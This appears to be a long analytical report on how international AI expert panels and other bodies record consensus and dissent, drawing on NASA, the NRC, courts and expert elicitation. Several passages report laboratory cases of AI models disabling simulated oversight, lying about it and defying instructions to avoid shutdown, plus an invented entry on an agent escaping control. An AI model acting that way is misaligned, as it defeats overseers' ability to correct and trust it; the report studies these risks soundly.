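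Suppose 30 of the UN panel's 40 members thought an AI agent could permanently escape human control within ten years, and ten doubted it. If the ten had argued their case and failed to persuade the others, all 40 might still let a warning stand as the panel's view. A minister who heard only that the panel agreed would probably assume that all 40 experts were worried. Beatty and Moore argue that such a group should report the division accurately along with its conclusion.

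The UN disclaimer warns readers not to assume that every member believes every sentence, but it doesn't identify the sentences members doubted. The same general disclaimer would cover a member who rejected the warning about loss of control and one who disliked a remark about AI toys.

Without a record of the discussions, readers also can't tell why any doubters gave way. A member might have accepted a sentence because the discussion had been fair. But the panel had only four months, so a member might instead have accepted it because the deadline was close and arguing further seemed pointless, which Resnick would call capitulation.

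The Safety Report has an even broader disclaimer that its text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any writer or adviser, or any government. Bengio, the chair, is responsible for the whole report but need not believe every sentence in it. This can be reasonable, because a good chair will sometimes print what the field thinks and leave out a personal opinion.

### Agreeing on what to study

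The Singapore Consensus comes from a conference that Singapore held in April 2025 and again in May 2026. For the 2026 edition, the writers started from research proposals in the Safety Report and similar documents, then the steering committee and participants commented on their drafts. The Singapore Consensus doesn't explain who had the final say when participants disagreed about a sentence.

The writers emphasized "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that competitors can share at little risk to themselves. They point out that Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety. AI developers could likewise share risk thresholds or methods for testing dangerous abilities. The agenda also covers subjects on which companies compete.

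This approach still produced several passages that are awkward for AI companies, even though staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba and Huawei contributed. The writers describe how OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly failed to reveal that its GPT-4o model was flattering users so heavily that it affirmed unhealthy behavior, including self-harm. OpenAI had already published its own account of this. The writers also note that some companies revised their safety frameworks when they crossed earlier risk thresholds, and warn that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

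These passages probably survived partly because they committed no company to anything. The document calls for more research, which many of the participants do for a living. But it also concedes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" to adopt good practices. Choosing those incentives is a policy question, and the organisers had left policy research out of scope. The participants could therefore agree that research was not enough, but not on what else to do.

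The report's agenda changed as the evidence changed. The 2025 edition had three parts, on assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition added a fourth, on helping society withstand failures, because the growing number of incidents showed that prevention alone was not working.

### Loss of control in the three documents

In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible because they think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

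Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions: what future systems will be able to do, whether those systems will tend to use their abilities to undermine control, and where people will deploy them. This comes close to the meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer propose, because readers learn what kind of evidence should change each side's view. Bengio and colleagues judged, on the evidence available before December 2025, that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control but were improving at relevant skills.

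They describe a trade-off without recommending a policy. Keeping AI out of critical systems such as power grids may mean losing some of its benefits, while allowing it in may increase the risk if safeguards fail.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns more bluntly that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The panel does not define loss of control, so the phrase could cover anything from an agent deleting the wrong files to a permanent loss of control. That vagueness may have made agreement easier, in the way Sunstein describes, because members with very different fears could accept the same words. When it discusses the risk, the panel doesn't mention the experts who find the severe scenarios implausible.

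The panel also gives less detail about the evidence. Its summary states that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. The Safety Report describes similar experiments and their conditions. In one, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The report adds that such models typically fail in basic ways or get caught. A reader of the UN summary could easily think the danger was closer than the experiments show.

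Although the UN panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, it calls for measurable requirements for human oversight, and for rules on liability and incident reporting that take account of AI agents. Its stated aim is that society should not "build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". The panel does not specify who should make these rules or at what point a system becomes too dangerous to build.

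In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition that includes people gradually handing power to AI systems. They agree with the Safety Report that current AI systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, and they call assessing this risk "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". But they report "credible fears" that some AI systems may soon spread through computer networks like an invasive species. As early signs, they cite projects in which AI agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. They admit that the science is immature but, like the UN panel, do not mention the experts who doubt the risk.

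The participants in Singapore propose research to develop tests that still work when a model knows it is being tested, ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and clear red lines. Unlike the EU's expert group, they didn't have to name any red lines themselves, only agree that somebody should work out where the lines belong.

The Safety Report describes the dispute best, likely because of the chair's authority and the principle that its writers should explain disagreement. They also had about eight pages for the subject, while the UN panel covered it mainly in a few paragraphs. The other two documents may be blunter partly because they drew on newer evidence, since both appeared in July 2026, after another half-year of rapid progress in AI.

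The three documents are also not independent judgements. Bengio chaired the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the Singapore steering committee, and both later documents draw on the Safety Report.

### A severe risk that stayed in

The search for agreement does not always remove severe and contested risks from a report. The UN report is a good test of this because the panel's 40 members come from many disciplines and from countries that include the United States, China and Russia. They still warn in their summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

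Several features of the process made the warning easier to accept. The members spoke for themselves and did not need a government's approval. They needed only a broad consensus, so no single sceptic could veto the text. The word "may" leaves the probability open, and a finding obliges nobody to act. The members also chose Bengio, who has long warned about these risks, as a co-chair. A panel with the same rules but different members might have written something milder.

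The panel does not tell readers how far experts disagree about loss of control, though it does report disagreement about the economy. It cites estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, alongside a scenario in which automation raises output roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and the use of AI to make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on that list, although only five months earlier the Safety Report had described expert opinion on it as varying greatly.

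This may have an innocent explanation. Economists have published numerical forecasts that a panel can easily compare, and the members may all have taken loss of control seriously. Or the more worried members may have feared that mentioning the doubters would weaken the warning. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without seeing the drafts.

A clearer loss came before the panel existed, when states in the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that restricted the panel's work to the non-military domain. The panel explains that it therefore left out autonomous weapons and the military aspects of chemical and biological threats. The scientists never had the chance to agree or disagree about these high-stakes subjects.

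### Did the panel smooth over its disagreements?

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report did not establish the panel's independence. One of their complaints is that the panel presented a "smoothed broad consensus", although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They think disagreement among 40 experts from different fields is normal, and that the panel is valuable because it can make disputes visible.

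They also object that the panel gives prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and much less attention to the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. They don't accuse anyone of bad faith, but without an account of how the panel ranked its topics, readers cannot know whether the emphasis came from the evidence or from the members' interests.

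Virginia Dignum is one of the two members who reportedly threatened to leave the EU's expert group over long-term risks. She also served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the scientific panel. Her position on frontier risks is a reason to check the claim about balance, though it doesn't weaken the argument about method.

That claim is only partly right. Two of the panel's eight main evidence sections deal mostly with the safety of frontier systems. The others cover subjects such as concentrated power, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights, often in detail. One passage describes how machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". This coverage matters more because the 2026 Safety Report, which has a narrower scope, had left concerns such as bias and privacy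 to bodies like the UN panel.

However, the headlines emphasize frontier risks. The "central warning" on the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. Someone who read only that page would get roughly the impression the critics describe.

Tucker and colleagues observe that the panel warns against relying on developers to assess their own systems, but bases many of its claims about AI's abilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Developers control access to their models, so outsiders often have little other evidence to use, but the panel could have explained how it allowed for this. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose their interests to the UN, but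 the report doesn't include those declarations.

In its published answers, the UN addresses one of the critics' questions, whether states could filter the panel's findings, by stating that no UN body reviews or approves them. The panel also has a fair excuse in lack of time, since it wrote the report, which it called preliminary, within four months of its first meeting. But it lists more consultation and shorter briefs on particular subjects as its next steps, and does not mention a decision rule.

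Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority views. Where members disagree, the panel would present the competing positions and the basis for each, and use graded statements of confidence, as the IPCC does.

This would let a company that opposed a safety rule quote the sceptics and ignore everyone else. But such a company can already do that with the Safety Report, and it could also accuse the UN panel of hiding the dispute. The panel's next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, so its members still have several months to agree on a rule.

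## Recording dissent: footnotes, minority reports and separate opinions

A group can publish a conclusion and still show that some of its members reject it. A *dissent record* is any published trace of disagreement, from a footnote to a separate opinion or a full minority report. Members who can't accept a text can use one instead of blocking the text or keeping quiet, so a contested risk can stay on record without anyone having a veto. How well this works depends on details that organisers often leave vague.

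If only members may file a dissent, an outsider who ran the relevant tests has to persuade a member to file one. Signing a dissent lets readers check the writer's interests but exposes the writer to pressure. A length limit keeps dissents readable, though a very short limit leaves room only for a complaint. Placement matters because many people read only the summary. The EU's expert group moved its examples of long-term risks to a footnote, which few readers would have noticed. If the majority has to answer a dissent, readers learn why the objection did not persuade it.

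| | International Court of Justice | US National Academies | US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Any judge in the case | Any committee member | Employees and contractors | Any individual or organisation in the agency |
| Signed | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a manager files for the person | In practice, yes |
| Length | No fixed limit | Short | No fixed limit, but a form sets the contents | No fixed limit |
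| Where it appears | Attached to the judgment | In the report, usually as an appendix | In a case file, which may become public | In internal records |
| Must anyone answer it? | No | No | Yes, in writing and with reasons | Yes, a more senior official decides |

*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of US government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes channels that only report a dissent to leaders from those that try to resolve it. Agencies mostly use the second kind for technical disputes. POGO found few public cases in which either kind had changed policy, though successes inside an agency may never become public.

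### Judges and scientific committees

In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be legal. The judges split seven to seven on the central paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided it. In that paragraph, the court found the threat or use of nuclear weapons generally illegal, but left open whether it could be legal in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. All 14 judges attached an opinion or a declaration. Three of the dissenters thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every circumstance, and others objected for quite different reasons. Without these opinions, readers could have taken the paragraph for a shared view.

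The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment and keeps its votes secret. Defenders of this rule argue that it protects judges from the governments that decide whether to reappoint them.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, are a closer model for a scientific panel than courts are, because a panel can only persuade, whereas a court's judgment binds the parties however many judges dissent. In 2002 most members of an Academies committee on fuel economy concluded that making cars smaller and lighter had probably caused 1,300 to 2,600 extra deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, thought the evidence was too uncertain for that conclusion and explained why in an appendix. The main text attributed the estimate to "the majority of the committee", so readers who skipped the appendix could still see that members disagreed.

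### A right to a reasoned answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has two procedures for employees who disagree. They can file a *non-concurrence* against a document still in draft. Once the agency has adopted a position, they can file a *differing professional opinion* (NRC, 2023).

Employees normally have to raise the problem with managers first. They then fill in a form that states the agency's position, their disagreement, its importance for safety and what could happen if nothing changes. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the case, and one member normally comes from a list the employee suggests. No panel member should have authority over the employee, and as far as possible none should have helped form the disputed position.

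Before it starts, the panel has to agree with the employee on a short summary of the issues, which makes it harder for the panel to answer a weaker objection than the one the employee raised. The employee's motives should play no part in the review. A senior manager then reads the panel's report, which is not binding, and sends the employee a written decision with reasons. Employees can appeal, usually to the agency's executive director, but contractors cannot.

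The procedure is much better at getting dissenting employees an answer than at informing the public. Managers decide whether to release the file, even if the employee wants it published. When staff send the commissioners a document that is the subject of a dissent, they must enclose the file, but they can leave the dissent out of the document itself.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that employees use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, although the agency makes thousands of decisions. The NRC previously aimed to resolve a differing professional opinion within 135 business days, or about six months, and often took longer. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 business days, depending on how much the issue matters for safety. The executive director, Mike King, said many past cases had not been very significant for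 safety and that reviews would remain thorough.

A panel on frontier AI would also need quick answers, since a developer could release a new model within six months. The agency's old schedule gave the reviewers alone 75 business days. The new target of roughly two to four weeks may allow enough time to check a calculation but not to run a new experiment. The agency now also ranks each issue's importance for safety at the start, which is risky when the employee and the agency disagree about that importance.

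### NASA after Columbia

In 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts, because a piece of foam had punched a hole in its wing during launch. Investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle program's budget and schedule. NASA eventually gave its engineering, safety and medical officials a chain of command separate from that of project managers.

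Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explain how an employee can use this chain to challenge a decision. The two sides write down what they disagree about, each sets out the risks as it sees them, and an official decides. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal level by level, up to the head of NASA. The threshold for dissent is high, since "I can live with it" does not qualify according to *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an early set of NASA training slides.

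A 2006 shuttle launch was an early test of how NASA handled open disagreement. Kestenbaum (2006) reported that about 20 senior officials voted on whether *Discovery* should fly, and that two voted no: the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. Both were worried about foam, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, they still considered the launch acceptable because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station and wait for a rescue flight. Fox News' *NASA Safety Chief Comes Out Against Discovery Launch* adds that they could have appealed privately to NASA's head, Michael Griffin, but chose not to. O'Connor said he would have appealed if he had thought the crew's lives were in danger.

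Griffin approved the launch. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* (2006), he argued that an agency that waits for unanimity does not really make decisions: "We just make sure that no one is unhappy." *Discovery* returned safely, but this doesn't prove the dissenters wrong, because even a fairly dangerous launch usually succeeds. The public could at least see who had objected, why, and who was responsible for the decision.

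The procedure seems to have helped less in 2024, when thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner spacecraft as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA spent weeks deciding whether the astronauts should return in it. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes an investigation, published in February 2026, that based its organisational findings on 66 interviews. The investigators found that overly optimistic presentations had "discouraged dissenting views", and one interviewee compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Some people felt that NASA had to show the spacecraft was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

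Timing was part of the problem. During the flight, The Space Review reported that officials had answered rumors of formal dissents by saying NASA had not decided anything yet, so there was nothing to dissent from. Officials later described the decision to bring Starliner back empty as unanimous. The objectors may have got the outcome they wanted without a formal dissent, but only after meetings that several interviewees remembered as hostile. An AI panel could avoid this problem by accepting dissents against drafts as well as final texts, as the NRC does.

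### Why so few people dissent

The IPCC also requires that, if governments and authors cannot agree when they approve a report, the differing views be explained and, on request, recorded. Yet formal minority reports are rare. Hulme quotes the foreword to the panel's first scientific report, from 1990, which acknowledged "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". Readers can tell from that sentence that people disagreed, but they cannot use it to assess the dissenting opinions.

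Recording dissent can harm a person's standing at work. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey of NRC employees who had filed formal objections. Of those who replied, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views.

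An internal study in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) warns against generalising from these surveys, because few people had used the procedures and the answers recorded perceptions. A 2010 audit confirmed that several employees' ratings had fallen straight after they filed a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the filings caused this. The internal study found no conclusive evidence that reprisals were widespread.

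Fear of reprisals can still keep people quiet. In a 2015 survey of NRC staff, about 15% said they would not use the procedures, and 82% of those, or roughly one employee in eight, gave negative consequences as the reason. About a third of staff thought that using the procedures harmed careers, and about half did not know whether it did. The general climate had improved, though, with the share who thought it was safe to speak up at the agency rising from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

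Judges with secure jobs face a milder version of the same pressure. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, Landes and Posner found that US federal appeals judges dissented less often in smaller courts, where they sit with the same colleagues more frequently, and when they had more cases. A dissent takes time to write, and it also makes work for the majority, whose opinions were longer when someone dissented.

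Even if every member of an expert panel were willing to dissent, the panel wouldn't have time to deal with every disagreement. If 40 members reviewed a report with 200 findings and each strongly disagreed with 1% of them, there would be 80 dissents. Members therefore have to let most disagreements go, and a report with no dissents probably contains many sentences that some member thinks are wrong.

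Members may also keep quiet to protect the group's authority. Hulme points out that many of the IPCC's critics think proper science should lead to unanimous agreement, so they treat any dissent as proof that the consensus is false. A scientist with a small objection may reasonably decide not to raise it because these critics could quote it.

A member who threatens to dissent can change the text without filing a dissent. The others might agree to replace "likely" with "possible", for example, or to strengthen a warning. An empty dissent record is therefore hard to interpret, including under the first International AI Safety Report's rule that advisers could have differing views noted. Publishing drafts would help readers tell a text that everyone accepted from one that members had changed to avoid a dissent.

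### Protecting dissenters

The NRC forbids reprisals and lets employees hide their identity by asking a manager to file an opinion for them. It does not accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, because the reviewers need someone to question. An AI panel could copy this arrangement for company staff, with the chair checking each person's identity and interests. But some staff would rely on test results that only a few colleagues have seen, so their employer might easily guess who they were.

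A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether an employer has punished dissent. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had been carried out, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement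 on safety.

Both accounts come from parties with a stake in the outcome, and outsiders cannot easily tell which is right. A company can restrict sensitive information for good reasons or to silence people. Such disputes would be easier to resolve if there were clear rules, made in advance, about what staff may tell an outside panel, and an independent person to decide doubtful cases. Without such rules, colleagues may decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

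### Does visible dissent weaken a warning?

The main objection to publishing dissents is that they will make readers take a warning less seriously. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate change. In 2015 van der Linden and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,104 Americans. Those who read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 13 percentage points. Their own beliefs, worry and support for action changed much less.

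A 2024 study led by Bojana Većkalov and Sandra Geiger tested the same message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. The message reduced misperceptions of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate effect. It raised belief in climate change by at most 0.10 standard deviations and worry by about 0.05, and it did not directly increase support for public action. Announcing a consensus therefore corrects people's view of what scientists think but does little by itself to increase support for action.

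Dissent may have a stronger effect on policy. In *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Aklin and Urpelainen told Americans about different levels of scientific agreement on an environmental problem. Hearing about even a small sceptical minority reduced support for regulation. This is good evidence for the objection, though the respondents were members of the public reading a short description. A minister's advisers would have more time and could ask for the minority's reasons.

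Van der Linden and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a published dissent in a 2017 experiment with 2,167 people. Some participants read a petition claiming that more than 31,000 American scientists rejected the case that climate change is dangerous.

| What participants read | Change in their estimate of scientific agreement |
|---|---|
| The 97% message | Up 20 points |
| The petition | Down 9 points |
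| The message, then the petition | Almost none |
| The message, a general warning about misleading claims, then the petition | Up 6.5 points |
| The message, a detailed rebuttal, then the petition | Up 13 points |

Readers of the detailed rebuttal learned, for example, that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that some of the names were fake. An answer printed beside a dissent could therefore preserve much of a warning's effect. But the experiment measured how much readers' views changed, not whether those views were right. A mistaken majority could use the same method to discredit a sincere colleague.

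Reporting the size of a minority may also limit the damage. The 97% message implies that 3% of scientists disagree, yet it still raises people's estimates of agreement. Experts on AI risk are much more divided, so a panel can't honestly claim a similar consensus. Some dissenters will think the majority's warning is too weak, and none of these experiments tested how readers respond to that kind of dissent.

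### False balance

A published dissent can also make a small minority look like half the field. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural changes explained it, although most climate scientists held the first view.

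Interested parties can exploit this habit. In 1969 a tobacco company wrote in an internal memo that "Doubt is our product" and called doubt the best way to compete with the evidence against smoking. An AI developer facing expensive tests could similarly encourage a friendly panel member to dissent, then quote the dissent to legislators as proof that the science was unsettled.

A panel can reduce this danger by stating how many members support each position, naming the dissenters and their interests, and asking for evidence. It should not reject a dissent just because it helps a company, since the dissent may still be correct. Hulme describes an argument that publishing minority views can even increase the authority of science, because it shows that the procedure was fair. On this view, organisers should help members write minority reports as well as permit them.

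### A model entry

The example below applies these rules to an invented panel of 20 scientists. The experiments and projects it mentions are real and come from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Majority finding | AI agents cannot yet permanently escape human control. Whether they could do so within three years is uncertain (low confidence). 15 members support this finding, four dissent and one takes no position. |
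| Dissenting claim | There is at least a 10% chance that within three years an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and keep running despite a determined effort to remove it. |
| Who holds it | Four named members: two university security researchers, one employee of an AI developer, and one member of a charity that campaigns on this risk. |
| Evidence | In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Some projects have AI agents earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. The dissenters accept that neither result shows an agent surviving an attempt to remove it. |
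| What would change their minds | Three independent teams give the strongest available agents a realistic chance to spread through a sealed test network. If defenders remove every copy within a day, the dissenters will lower their estimate to below 2%. |
| The majority's answer | We accept the laboratory results, but the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and the instruction was unusually extreme. We do not think the evidence supports a figure of 10%. If an agent survives the proposed test for a week, we will withdraw our finding. We recommend that the test take place before our next report. |

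The panel's summary would carry the majority finding and, directly after it, one sentence: "Four of the 20 members put the chance of such an escape within three years at 10% or more." A government that read only the summary would then know that a fifth of the panel saw a substantial risk. The full entry is short enough for a busy official to read, and the sealed-network test lets both sides test their positions instead of repeating them. But neither side's commitment to change its mind would cover intermediate results, such as an agent surviving for two days, so the panel would need to discuss these before the test began.

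## Structured disagreement: elicitation, forecasting and adversarial collaboration

In the invented entry on AI agents, four dissenters gave a probability and named a test that would change it. The other 16 members gave no number, so a reader could not tell whether they put the chance of escape at 5% or at almost nothing. *Structured disagreement* covers procedures that draw out, measure and explain such differences instead of removing them. The Delphi study and Cooke's method are forms of *expert elicitation*, in which experts individually give probability judgements under fixed rules. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to design a test of their dispute.

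### Anonymous rounds

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Saeri and colleagues followed its usual steps in their study of 24 AI risks. In September 2025 the experts worked alone. For each risk in their own field, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could add their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw the group's answers and reasons, without names, and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

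Anonymity protects a junior researcher who disagrees with a famous one, but participants still see where most of the group stands and may move towards the majority view without learning anything. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland. Students who saw one another's estimates gave more similar answers, but the groups did not become more accurate. Delphi organisers add to this pressure if they ask only the outliers to explain their answers, or keep adding rounds until the answers converge. Agreement can also grow because the people who disagree most drop out.

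Saeri and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They ran a fixed number of rounds and pre-filled each expert's earlier answers, so experts could keep their opinions without effort. They also set no consensus threshold for severity. Most severity scores were close to "substantial", the middle of the scale, but the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. If the organisers had required one agreed rating, they might have published "substantial" and left out that disagreement.

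They did use a threshold for agreement on who is vulnerable to each risk. At least 90% of experts had to be within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% had to choose the median itself. The experts met this threshold for 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but for only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a median at the top of the scale already means that about half the experts chose the top score, while a median in the middle can come from a group split between high and low scores.

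### The Delphi ranking and the agreed texts

The table shows the experts' estimates alongside some of the documents that groups have agreed on. It includes the five risks with the highest average severity and two others that the experts thought would remain dangerous even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, current practice | Same, with practical measures | Place in agreed texts |
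|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Central at Bletchley and Seoul |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Seoul text lists chemical and biological weapons |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Covered by the UN panel; no heading among Singapore's policy areas |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | No heading among Singapore's policy areas |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Main safety promise in the Paris statement |
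| Environmental harm | Above 10% | 12% | Energy is a main theme in Paris and New Delhi |
| Inequality and unemployment | Above 10% | 11% | Jobs are a main theme in Paris and New Delhi |

Together, the agreed texts cover most of the risks on this list, so they don't omit severe risks as a class. But the only safety promise made in Paris concerned the risk with the lowest chance of catastrophe among the five most severe. The texts also give little separate space to racing between developers, which somebody would have to slow down to fix. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues discuss competition as an obstacle to managing risks, not as a risk in its own right.

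Consensus texts can also give a contested risk more prominence than a survey does. The Singapore document by Bengio and colleagues has a separate section on assessing loss of control. In the Delphi survey, the closest category, misalignment, was not among the top five, and practical measures would cut its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe from about 17% to 9%.

Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to name the three risks that worried them most. Only 26.8% named the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, so a panel that listed only the risks in most members' top three would have listed none.

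### Weighting experts by their record

A Delphi study normally gives every expert equal weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The ice-sheet survey behind the IPCC's dashed curve used his method.

An analyst first writes perhaps 10 to 20 questions from the experts' field whose answers the analyst knows, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure that it is equally likely to be above or below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high figures, and one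 above the high figure.

The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck. If *n* is the number of questions, *sᵢ* the share of true values in each band and *pᵢ* the expected share, the analyst calculates

2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and looks up the result in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *information score* is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Here is an invented example with 20 questions:

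| Expert | True values in the four bands | Calibration | Information | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.8 | 46% |
| B | 2, 9, 7, 2 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 54% |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 2.5 | Almost none |

C's ranges should have contained the true value about 18 times but did so only 10 times, and their narrowness can't make up for that. Suppose the experts then estimate next year's losses from a kind of cyberattack, and their answers imply chances of 10%, 4% and 60% that losses will exceed $10 billion. The combined estimate is 25% if the experts are weighted equally and 7% with Cooke's weights.

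Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, re-examined 33 studies by setting experts' weights from their answers to some of the test questions and checking those weights on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in most of the studies. But the method depends on how well performance on the test questions predicts performance on the real one. An analyst can test AI experts on next year's cybercrime losses, but the expert who does best may have no special insight into whether people will lose control of AI.

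### One number for two camps

Suppose 11 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% and 11 put it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, which are 0.25 and about 0.001. This gives odds of about 0.0158, or a probability of about 1.6%. None of the 22 experts believes either figure. The median is no better, because any number between 0.1% and 20% has 11 experts on each side.

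Both averages can be reasonable. For a minister who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which, the arithmetic mean of 10% is the correct probability to use. The geometric mean treats each expert's odds more like a separate piece of evidence, so it is very sensitive to extreme confidence. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.1% to 0.001%, the arithmetic mean would stay at about 10%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.16%. An analyst who publishes only one number makes an important choice that few readers will notice, and publishing the two clusters of estimates avoids this problem.

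### When disagreement improves the answer

The political theorist Hélène Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page argue in *Deliberation and Disagreement* (2015) that groups should seek agreement when solving problems but not necessarily when making predictions. If one member of a panel finds a flaw in a safety test, the others can check it, so their agreement is a sign of progress. But nobody can check a prediction in advance, and a group predicts well partly because its members think about the question differently and their errors cancel out.

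The squared error of a group's average prediction always equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose three experts predict 6, 12 and 15 serious AI incidents next year, and the true number is 10. Their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of 1 (the members' average squared error of 15 minus the variance of 14). If discussion leads all three to settle on 12, the members' average squared error falls from 15 to 4, but the group's squared error rises from 1 to 4 because their errors no longer offset one another.

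Variety doesn't help if everyone errs in the same direction, as they might if they all relied on one developer's tests. But the argument is still a reason for an AI panel to try to agree on how to test a model while keeping its members' forecasts separate.

A panel whose members all think alike could appoint a devil's advocate, but it would probably do better to recruit someone who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups in which someone played the part. Role-playing worked less well even when the advocate really held the position they argued for. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for their original view. These were small laboratory groups, and producing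 more good ideas doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

### Opponents as co-authors

In an adversarial collaboration, people who sincerely disagree first state exactly what they disagree about, then design a study together and agree before seeing the data on what each result would mean. A neutral colleague may settle disputes, and the opponents publish the results jointly. For example, in *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry*, Bowes and colleagues (2025) tested whether conservatives, people at both extremes, or neither group are especially slow to change their beliefs when they see evidence. They ran two studies with 6,181 people and concluded that the answer depended on the question.

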